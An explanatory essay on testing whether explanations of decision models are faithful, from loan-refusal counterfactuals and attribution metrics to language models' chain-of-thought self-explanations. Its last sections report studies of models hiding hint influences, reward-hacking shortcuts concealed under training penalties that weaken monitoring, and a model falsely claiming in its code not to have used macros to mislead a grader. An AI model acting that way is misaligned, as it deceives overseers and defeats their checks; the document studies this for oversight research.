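| Income | Missed payments | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | approve |
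| 32,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | approve |
| 24,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |

Each row is a true statement about the function, and anyone with access to the model can check it with one query. A counterfactual also resolves the ambiguity that remains when Shapley values assign half the credit to each of two problems. If the lender refuses people with either problem, an applicant with both would need to correct both to be approved. If it refuses only people with both, correcting one is enough. At the postcode lender, a search would find that changing the applicant's income never changes the decision, so the tool could not produce the false letter.

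A counterfactual is true only of the altered application it describes. An income of 60,000 dollars might not lead to approval even if a lower income would, because an opaque model's output can rise and then fall as income increases. Counterfactuals also cannot distinguish the counter from the tie-breaker.

The distance d determines which row the applicant receives. The first row requires 28,000 dollars more income, and the second requires 12,000 dollars more and a clean payment record. If d adds up the changes, the second row is closer only when one missed payment counts for less than 16,000 dollars. The model does not set this rate. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the distribution of the training data cannot settle it either, because the data cannot show how hard each change is for a particular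 person.

Barocas and colleagues identify other assumptions that are easy to overlook. A recommended change has to be something a person can do without disturbing the rest of her life. An applicant who changes jobs to earn $48,000 may then be penalised for her short job history. The model also has to stay the same until she reapplies. They see the same problems in the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires, because both kinds of explanation include some features and omit the rest. Whoever selects the features has considerable power, and nobody checks how they use it. A lender could give every applicant a true counterfactual about income and never mention that a different postcode would have been enough.

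For loan applicants, TS 6254 suggests restricting the search to features they can control, which makes such omissions more likely. If the restricted search finds nothing, an honest lender has to say so in the letter. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals, but this helps only if the lender does not choose them all from the same few features.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

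All these methods try to recover reasons from a model that doesn't display them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making serious decisions should not use such models. The argument has three main premises.

1. An interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one, at least when the features are meaningful.
2. An explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself.
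3. In courts, hospitals and similar settings, acting on a wrong explanation can do great harm.

Together they support the burden of proof described earlier, which falls on anyone who wants to use an opaque model.

The first premise is empirical, and Krishna and colleagues provide some evidence on it in passing. Before comparing explanations, they trained four kinds of model on data about defendants and borrowers. The figures below are the percentages of test cases that each kind of model got right.

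| Model | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 84 | 74 |
| gradient-boosted trees | 83 | 69 |
| random forest | 82 | 75 |
| neural network | 84 | 70 |

The readable model tied for first place on one dataset and came within a point of first on the other. The borrowers' test set had only 200 people, so one point is two people, and even the five-point gap is weak evidence. A bank with millions of records might gain more accuracy from an opaque model. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Nobody would expect a formula with four numbers to compete on images and text, although Rudin gives an example from computer vision in which an interpretable model could replace an opaque one. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes a compromise, a neural network that builds its prediction from the contributions of groups of features. These contributions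 are part of the computation, but how the network arrives at each one can remain opaque.

The second premise is too strong, because a simplified explanation can still be true. The premise fits global surrogates better. Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. Müller and colleagues require perfect agreement on recorded cases, but even that would leave the model's reasons in doubt, as the income surrogate showed.

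Few people dispute the third premise, but less accurate decisions also do harm. If an opaque model detected more cancers than any readable one, a hospital might reasonably prefer it, as Rudin's rule allows, and test its explanations as well as it could.

Companies may also object that a readable model exposes trade secrets and is easier to manipulate, as ITI argued about source code. Barocas and colleagues observe that useful explanations already conflict with keeping a model hidden, so hiding it protects trade secrets only when the explanations are poor.

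Even in an interpretable model with four visible numbers, the main reason for a refusal depends on the baseline, as it did with integrated gradients. But a reader who has the formula can check the result and try another baseline, which an applicant to an opaque lender cannot do.

For ordinary lending, the evidence favours Rudin. If a simple surrogate matches a model closely enough to explain its decisions, the lender should ask why it doesn't use the surrogate instead. The postcode lender could replace its model with the income surrogate immediately. No decision in the existing records would change, all 400 refusal letters would become true, and the well-paid nurse from the south would get her loan.

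## Tests of faithfulness that a standard could require

A lender that keeps its neural network needs another way to show that its refusal letters are true. To require this, a standards body would have to specify a test by defining the quantity to measure, describing a procedure that gives the same result whoever runs it, and setting a passing score. It would also need a reason to believe that a product that passes has the property being tested. A test of whether a table tips over under a stated load meets all these conditions. Published measures of faithfulness usually have a clear procedure, but it is much less clear what a good score means.

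The simplest test is output fidelity. A standard could require 95 percent agreement between the surrogate and the model, but the income surrogate would pass unless the standard also required invented test cases, such as a high earner in the south. Even then, passing would not satisfy NIST's accuracy principle, which requires more than good predictions. Most other tests check the stated reasons directly by changing the parts of the input that the explanation names.

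### Taking away the stated reasons

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that highlight words in a text, proposed two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the tester deletes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those words. If s(x) is the probability that the model gives to its original output, and R is the set of features that the explanation names:

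comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

Suppose a lender's model gives a 0.9 probability of refusal to anyone with high debt and a short job history, 0.6 to anyone else with a low income, and 0.1 to everyone else. An applicant has all three problems, so the model gives her 0.9. The tester removes a problem by replacing its value with a harmless one.

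| Reasons given | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| low income | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| high debt and short job history | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "high debt" above "low income", and sufficiency does the reverse. Both rankings are correct, because the applicant's result depended on her debt, but a low income would have made refusal fairly likely even without her other problems. In the terms of TS 6254, comprehensiveness is closer to a test for rationales and sufficiency to a test for justifications. A standard that used sufficiency alone would rank "low income" above "high debt", although her income made no difference to her result.

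The last row has the best scores on both measures because an explanation that names every word always does. DeYoung and colleagues therefore limit the number of words an explanation can name. They either use the average number that people highlighted in similar texts or average the scores over a series of fixed shares, from 1 to 50 percent of the words. A committee would also have to choose a limit.

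Choosing a passing score would be harder. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, LIME's average comprehensiveness ranged from 0.006 to 0.437, depending on the task and the model, so no single number would suit every case. Comparing each method with words picked at random is more informative. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 and random words scored 0.058. The two measures also disagreed on those reviews, where explanations based on gradients did better than those based on attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and do not claim that their measures are the best.

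### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, testers usually remove pixels in steps. In a deletion test, they replace the pixels that the map scores highest with filler, such as black or random noise, then the next highest, and record the model's output each time. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. If the model's confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.1 under one map and from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.1 under another, the averages are 0.43 and 0.60, so the first map scores better. An insertion test starts with only filler and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

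The choice of filler can change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking changed with the filler. They also proved that, for linear models, integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion score if the tester fills in zeros, while the plain gradient does if the tester adds random noise instead.

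The choice of filler affects a deletion test for the same reason the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients. In the refused-loan case, the test would count against "low income" as a reason if the filler were an income of zero, and in its favour if the filler were 60,000 dollars.

Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave more stable rankings, but they do not count this in its favour. About 80 percent of a map's insertion score builds up while the image is still very unlike anything in the training data. A map scores well if it gets the image out of that state in a few steps, which is not the same as finding the pixels that mattered in the original photograph. None of the usual fillers both removed the information in an image and kept the image reasonably normal. Picard and colleagues designed a filler that does better, but it must be computed separately for each network, so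 a standard that adopted it would test every product with a different filler.

### Infidelity

Some measures test the size of each score in an attribution, not just which features come first. One of these is infidelity, for which Shanklin and colleagues give this formula:

infidelity = average over I of [ φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. According to the scores, the output should fall by φ · I, and the tester compares this with the actual fall. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

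For the refused-loan formula, the weights (0.05 for income, −0.8 for missed payments and −0.04 for debt) have zero infidelity whatever the tester changes, but SHAP values can have high infidelity. If the average income is 60,000 dollars, the SHAP value for the applicant's income is −2.0, which correctly compares her with the average applicant. Used as a rate of change in the infidelity formula, that value implies that an extra 1,000 dollars of income will lower her loan score by 2.0. The extra income actually raises her score by 0.05, so the squared error is about 4.2. A standard that required low infidelity would fail a correct explanation of a model that anyone can read, unless it specified which kind of attribution the test was for.

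### Inputs that the model has never seen

A deeper problem with tests that remove features is that they create inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph full of grey holes or a film review with half its words missing. Training adjusts a model to behave sensibly on inputs like those in its training data, so nothing in training determines how it will respond to these damaged ones. If its confidence falls, the tester may have removed the evidence, or the model may handle damaged inputs badly.

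In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent accuracy. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

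They proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this.

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method.

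They compared each method with random rankings and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal on all three image datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better than random. The experiment required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, which is more than most assessors could carry out.

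Retraining also means that ROAR tests a new network, not the one that needs explaining. Suppose an assessor at the postcode lender tests an explanation that correctly names the postcode. She removes the postcodes and trains a new model. Postcode and income always go together in the records, so the new model can use income instead and is just as accurate as the old one. The postcode therefore appears unimportant under ROAR, and an explanation that wrongly named income would get the same result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the tester has removed every redundant feature, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop as the share of features removed increases.

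Another objection is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out, but the retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the blank patch, and the good map gets a poor score. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that its outline is hard to detect. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99 percent. But as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, this filling method depends on the properties of images, so ROAD cannot test an explanation of a loan refusal.

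In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found a problem that ROAD does not solve. They removed 90 percent of each photograph in a collection of bird images, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 62 percent accuracy with the scattered pixels removed and 5 percent with the rectangle removed. Neither choice depends on the model, but under ROAR the rectangle would look like an excellent explanation.

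Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. The finding also complicates any rule that an explanation must beat a random one, because whether an explanation passes depends on which random explanation the committee chooses.

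### Models whose reasons are known

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that runs unit tests on explanation methods, notes that most measures give only a rough comparison between methods. They cannot show how good a method is in absolute terms because nobody knows the correct explanation. An assessor can avoid this problem by building a model that works in a known way and checking whether the explanation method identifies how it works. This is close to what Burt and Hall proposed to NIST.

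A standard could require testing an explanation tool on a model built to decide for a known reason. The test would measure how often the tool names the right feature, and a committee could reasonably require a score near 100 percent. It is hard to ensure that the model uses the intended feature. An assessor might assign decisions in a lender's records by postcode alone and train a network on them. But if the high earners in the records all live in the north and the low earners all live in the south, the network could learn to use income instead. The assessor would have to add invented applicants who earn well in the south or badly in the north, so that only a model that used postcode could get them right. Writing the rule into the model by hand is safer, but that rule may be much simpler than what a real network learns.

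A pass would show that the tool can find the kind of reasons the assessor planted in the test model, but not that any particular refusal letter is true, because the lender's real model may combine features in ways the test model did not. The test is still useful for rejecting tools. No lender should rely on a tool that gives income as the reason for a refusal when the assessor built the model to use only the postcode.

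### Whether the measures agree

Researchers can also use models whose reasons are known to test the measures themselves. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree classifies an image by checking single pixels in sequence, so they could list exactly which pixels it had used. They scored these lists with four measures, using one set from images with plain black backgrounds and another from images with textured backgrounds.

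| Measure | Score that counts as perfect | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Both faithfulness measures check whether removing higher-scoring pixels causes larger changes. Region perturbation is a form of deletion test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

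The experiment is too hard on the measures. Region perturbation averages how far the output falls, and the values the trees had to predict never exceed about 0.92, so even a perfect explanation could hardly score 1. The explanations were also less perfect than the study assumes. They list the right pixels, but they score each one by how well the tree's question about it sorted the training images, not by how much it affected the output for the image being explained. Low marks from a measure that checks the sizes of the scores would therefore be justified. The fall on textured backgrounds is more worrying. Black filler blends into a black background but produces strange images on a textured one, so the result fits the other evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort these tests.

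*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary between tasks and models.

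Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that the measures score different claims, which they support by rewriting eight measures in a common form, and that whether an explanation is faithful has a definite answer once somebody has specified the claim. This explains the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well. But it does not explain a deletion ranking that changes when the tester switches from black filler to noise, unless the filler is part of the claim, and few people who read a saliency map have a filler in mind.

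### The argument that nobody can measure faithfulness

Evidence of this kind supports an argument against requiring faithfulness at all. Some companies came close to making that argument in their comments on NIST's draft.

1. A standard should require only what an assessor can verify.
2. To verify that an explanation is faithful, an assessor needs a valid general measure of faithfulness.
3. No such measure exists.
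4. A standard should therefore not require faithful explanations.

The first premise is a sound rule for sentences that contain "shall", and the ISO/IEC Directives adopt it, but it does not apply to recommendations. It also allows requirements that are easy to verify and still protect readers, such as a rule that companies must label any explanation that nobody has tested against the model.

The second premise is false. "We refused you because of your low income" is a specific claim about one decision. An assessor can test it by raising the income on the application and running the model again to see whether the decision changes. This requires neither a general theory of faithfulness nor a scale from 0 to 1. It also takes less evidence to reject a false explanation than to certify a true one. The 400 income letters would fail the test once somebody submitted an application from a southern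 applicant with a high income.

A standard does not need a measure that works for every model and purpose, although the third premise is true of such a measure. Shanklin and colleagues show how a purpose can narrow the choices. Their example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons given in American credit refusals. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a very favourable reference, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval line, because a refusal letter is supposed to tell applicants where they fell short of approval.

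The purpose does not always determine which reasons an explanation should give. In another of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. A committee would have to decide whether a "main reason" is one with a high Shapley value or one whose correction would lower the score most, and it could publish its definition. Legislators may not decide this for the committee, since Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the EU's AI Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for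 explainability.

The third premise is most convincing for images and long texts, where nobody has agreed on what should replace a missing pixel or word. It is much weaker for loan applications, which have a small number of meaningful features and for which replacement values can come from many real applicants.

Companies will optimise for whatever a standard measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised a comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. A certificate based on such a score could be worse than no certificate, because buyers would trust it. This is a reason to use independent testers and unpublished test cases, and to avoid making a pass depend on any single published metric.

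### What a standard could require now

Several weaker requirements are verifiable today. The table shows how each would deal with the postcode lender, whose letters cite income.

| Requirement | What the assessor examines | Would it catch the false letters? |
|---|---|---|
| disclose the explanation method and its settings | documents | no, though an auditor could repeat the analysis |
| report several measures of faithfulness | a report | only if the tests include invented applicants |
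| pass a randomisation test | whether explanations change when the model does | no |
| use an interpretable model | the model | yes, because the rule about postcodes would be visible |
| change the stated reasons and run the model again | the new decisions | yes |

Disclosure takes little effort, and committees have no good reason to leave it out. It should cover the filler values in a deletion test and the sampling method behind a SHAP score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends that researchers use several different measures and report where the results differ. A standard that required this would set no passing score, so a company could comply with terrible results, but its customers would at least see them. A randomisation test has a clear result, but a standard that includes one should state that a pass proves little.

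Requiring an interpretable model would resolve the question of faithfulness for many lenders, since an assessor could check each letter against the model's formula. A committee would first have to define "interpretable", perhaps by limiting the number of features or the depth of a decision tree, and any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary. The requirement would also specify design, which the Directives discourage where a performance requirement is possible. DeYoung and colleagues include some models that are only partly readable. In these models, one component selects words from a text and a second receives only those words, so the selected words are certainly what the second component used, but the reason the first component selected them can remain unclear.

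A committee that preferred a performance requirement could write one for decisions with a few named features. The assessor replaces the value of every feature cited in the letter with that of a reference applicant just above the approval line. The letter passes if the model then approves the application, and if restoring any one of the original values makes the model refuse it again. In one example, the applicant has an income of $20,000, a debt of $10,000 and four missed payments, while the reference applicant has an income of $48,000 and no debts or missed payments.

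| Reasons in the letter | Score after replacing them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| low income | −2.4 | fails, because the model still refuses |
| low income and missed payments | 0.8 | passes |
| low income, missed payments and debt | 1.2 | fails, because the debt made no difference to the decision |

This test measures a defined quantity and has a natural threshold, the lender's own approval line. It takes one query for the whole letter and one for each reason, so a lender could run it on every refusal before sending the letter. But if a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and missed payments, a letter that truthfully cites both would fail, because correcting either one leads to approval. The standard would have to let such a letter pass if it told the applicant that either change would be enough. If several sets of reasons would pass, the lender could still choose the one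 it liked best. The test covers only the function, so a regulator who cares about the steps would also have to require a causal abstraction test.

A committee can't yet write an equivalent rule for chest X-rays, because replacing a suspected tumour with healthy tissue takes judgment, and two image editors may produce different scans. The committee could require developers to disclose how they made the saliency map and to pass a randomisation test. It could also forbid them from telling doctors that the map shows why the network made its diagnosis.

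## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A lender could also have a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, make the whole decision and write the letter. The lender would then need no separate explanation tool, because the model can give a reason along with its decision. How much an applicant can learn from that reason depends partly on whether the model writes it before or after the decision.

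### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by running a computation on all the text so far, including its own. If a model assessing a loan application writes "refuse" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. "Her income is too low" is a likely continuation of a text in which a lender has refused someone, whether or not income affected the decision. The explanation may still be right, since the model can draw on internal values it computed while reading the application, but nothing in the procedure makes it do so. People's explanations of their own past decisions are often unreliable in the same way.

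A chain of thought is the text a model writes before giving its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, mostly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. This text can influence the decision, because the model computes the decision from both the application and the reasoning. But the text might also have no effect. For example, the postcode might already have determined a refusal before the model writes three paragraphs about debt and income, so that it would refuse whatever those paragraphs contained. The text also doesn't show the numerical computation in the network's layers that produces each token.

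Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning influences its answer by altering that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, as summarised in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. In Anthropic's Claude models, the effect varied a great deal from task to task. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead made a model unlearn a reasoning step to see whether its prediction changed. Such tests can show that an answer depends on the stated reasoning, but not that the reasoning mentions everything else the answer depends on. A lender's model might therefore pass even if its decision depended on both its stated reasoning about income and a postcode it didn't mention.

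Lyu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. The program certainly produced the answer, but we still don't know why the model wrote that program. A lender could similarly have a language model write a scoring formula and use the formula to make decisions, but the formula would itself be an interpretable model, so the lender would have little need for the language model's explanation of itself. Young notes that the approach does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

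### The hint test

Researchers usually test what a chain of thought omits by introducing a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

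acknowledgement rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. As Young recounts, these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

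In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young used the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions on academic subjects. The table gives the two results from 2025 and Young's lowest and highest results.

| Model | Developer | Tested by | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
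| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yanda Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yanda Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | Young | 89.9% |

The highest figure suggests that a low rate is not inevitable. In Young's results, a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5 percent, and sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user prefers an answer, at 53.9 percent. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code. Cornish and Rogers found an even larger contrast on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The model may acknowledge harmful hints more often because they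 give it something to argue with, whereas helpful hints only make the answer easier to reach.

Small differences between these rates mean little, because the rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for sycophancy hints some classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. A keyword search can easily confuse a statement that the hint was present with a statement that it influenced the answer.

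That weakness also affects Young's most striking result. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. The effect on a refused applicant is the same either way, since a lender would normally send her only the final answer.

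*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This fits the distinction between a simplified explanation and a false one, since omitting the hint does not by itself make the rest of the text false. For example, a model might work through a chemistry problem, use each step, and let an expert's opinion decide between two close answers without mentioning it. The test can also detect an omission where there was none, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and the model may have switched to the hinted option by chance.

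This defence does not cover every case. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint but produced statements such as "I don't see any hints in this question". The defence is also weak when the omitted influence decided the outcome, as when a language model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but discusses only her debts in its reasoning.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

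Critics of the hint test also object that its hints are too easy to use. "An expert favours C" needs no decoding, so the model can use it without writing anything. A hint in a cipher that takes ten steps to decode might not be usable in this way. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back when a chain of steps is long enough. If it cannot decode the cipher without doing so, the decoding will appear in its written reasoning and show readers that it used the hint.

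On this view, written reasoning is most reliable where the task cannot be done without it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group METR, defend its value in the post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that developers monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile.

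The argument works well for catching elaborate misconduct, such as a plan to break into a computer system, but it is much less useful to a borrower who has been refused a loan. Using her postcode against her is no harder than using an expert's opinion, so a model can do it without writing it down. A monitor can also miss some instances, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly only has to be caught once, whereas the borrower needs the reason for one particular decision.

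As models improve, they can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An assessor who established that one model needed written reasoning for a task would have to check again for the next model.

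### When training rewards the look of the reasoning

The obvious way to train a model against unfaithful reasoning can make its reasoning less faithful. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each programming task that passes an automatic check. Honest work passes 60 percent of the time, and a shortcut that fools the check passes 90 percent of the time. The developer reads the reasoning and deducts half a point whenever it mentions the shortcut.

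| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| honest work | 0.6 |
| shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.4 |
| shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 |

Under the penalty, a model scores worst if it uses the shortcut and says so, and best if it uses the shortcut without mentioning it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores highest, so it will tend to produce silent use of the shortcut, even though the developer intended a different change. The same would happen if a lender trained a model on customers' ratings of its letters. "Your income is too low" would probably get better ratings than "you live in the south", so the model could learn to give income as the reason while still basing its decisions on where applicants live.

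Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

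Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. Someone monitoring only the words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had increased. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, those the reasoning never mentioned roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned at least in part fell by only about a tenth. A careful reader could therefore still find most shortcuts in the reasoning, but they were described in less obvious language.

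A comparable run, in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, showed no such decline in the words. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it rests on one small run and one comparison. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it is faithful either. Young cites a finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Some models also have considerable control over what their reasoning says. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores above all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its own chain of thought. A model with this ability may not misuse it, but the ability makes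 clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a language model's explanation of itself is unreliable, an investigator can try to examine the model's internal computation. As the model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. It is difficult to turn those numbers into something a person can read without inventing content that they don't represent.

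Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model for the purpose. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description from which the numbers can be recovered must contain much of their information. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

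FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

Like output fidelity, this score measures how useful a description is for prediction, not whether it is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

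The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and their rate stayed about the same as the reconstruction score rose. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad statements about a text's subject were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the effect of a single deletion is only weak evidence of whether a statement is true.

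An investigator can check those statements against the text. But she wants statements about what the model was "thinking", and she has no record to check those against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on indirect tests, the best of which are interventions.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A description of the model's activation suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the activation. The model then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had evidently captured something that influenced the output, but other factors may also have mattered, since the change worked only about half the time.

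Another experiment resembles a hint test. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty and fed the difference back in, odd answers became more common than with a random change of the same kind. The researchers had not inserted the word "odd", so the result is harder to dismiss as the model repeating a planted word.

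The method can also expose a false report. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The code already showed that the statement was false, and the descriptions added a possible reason for it.

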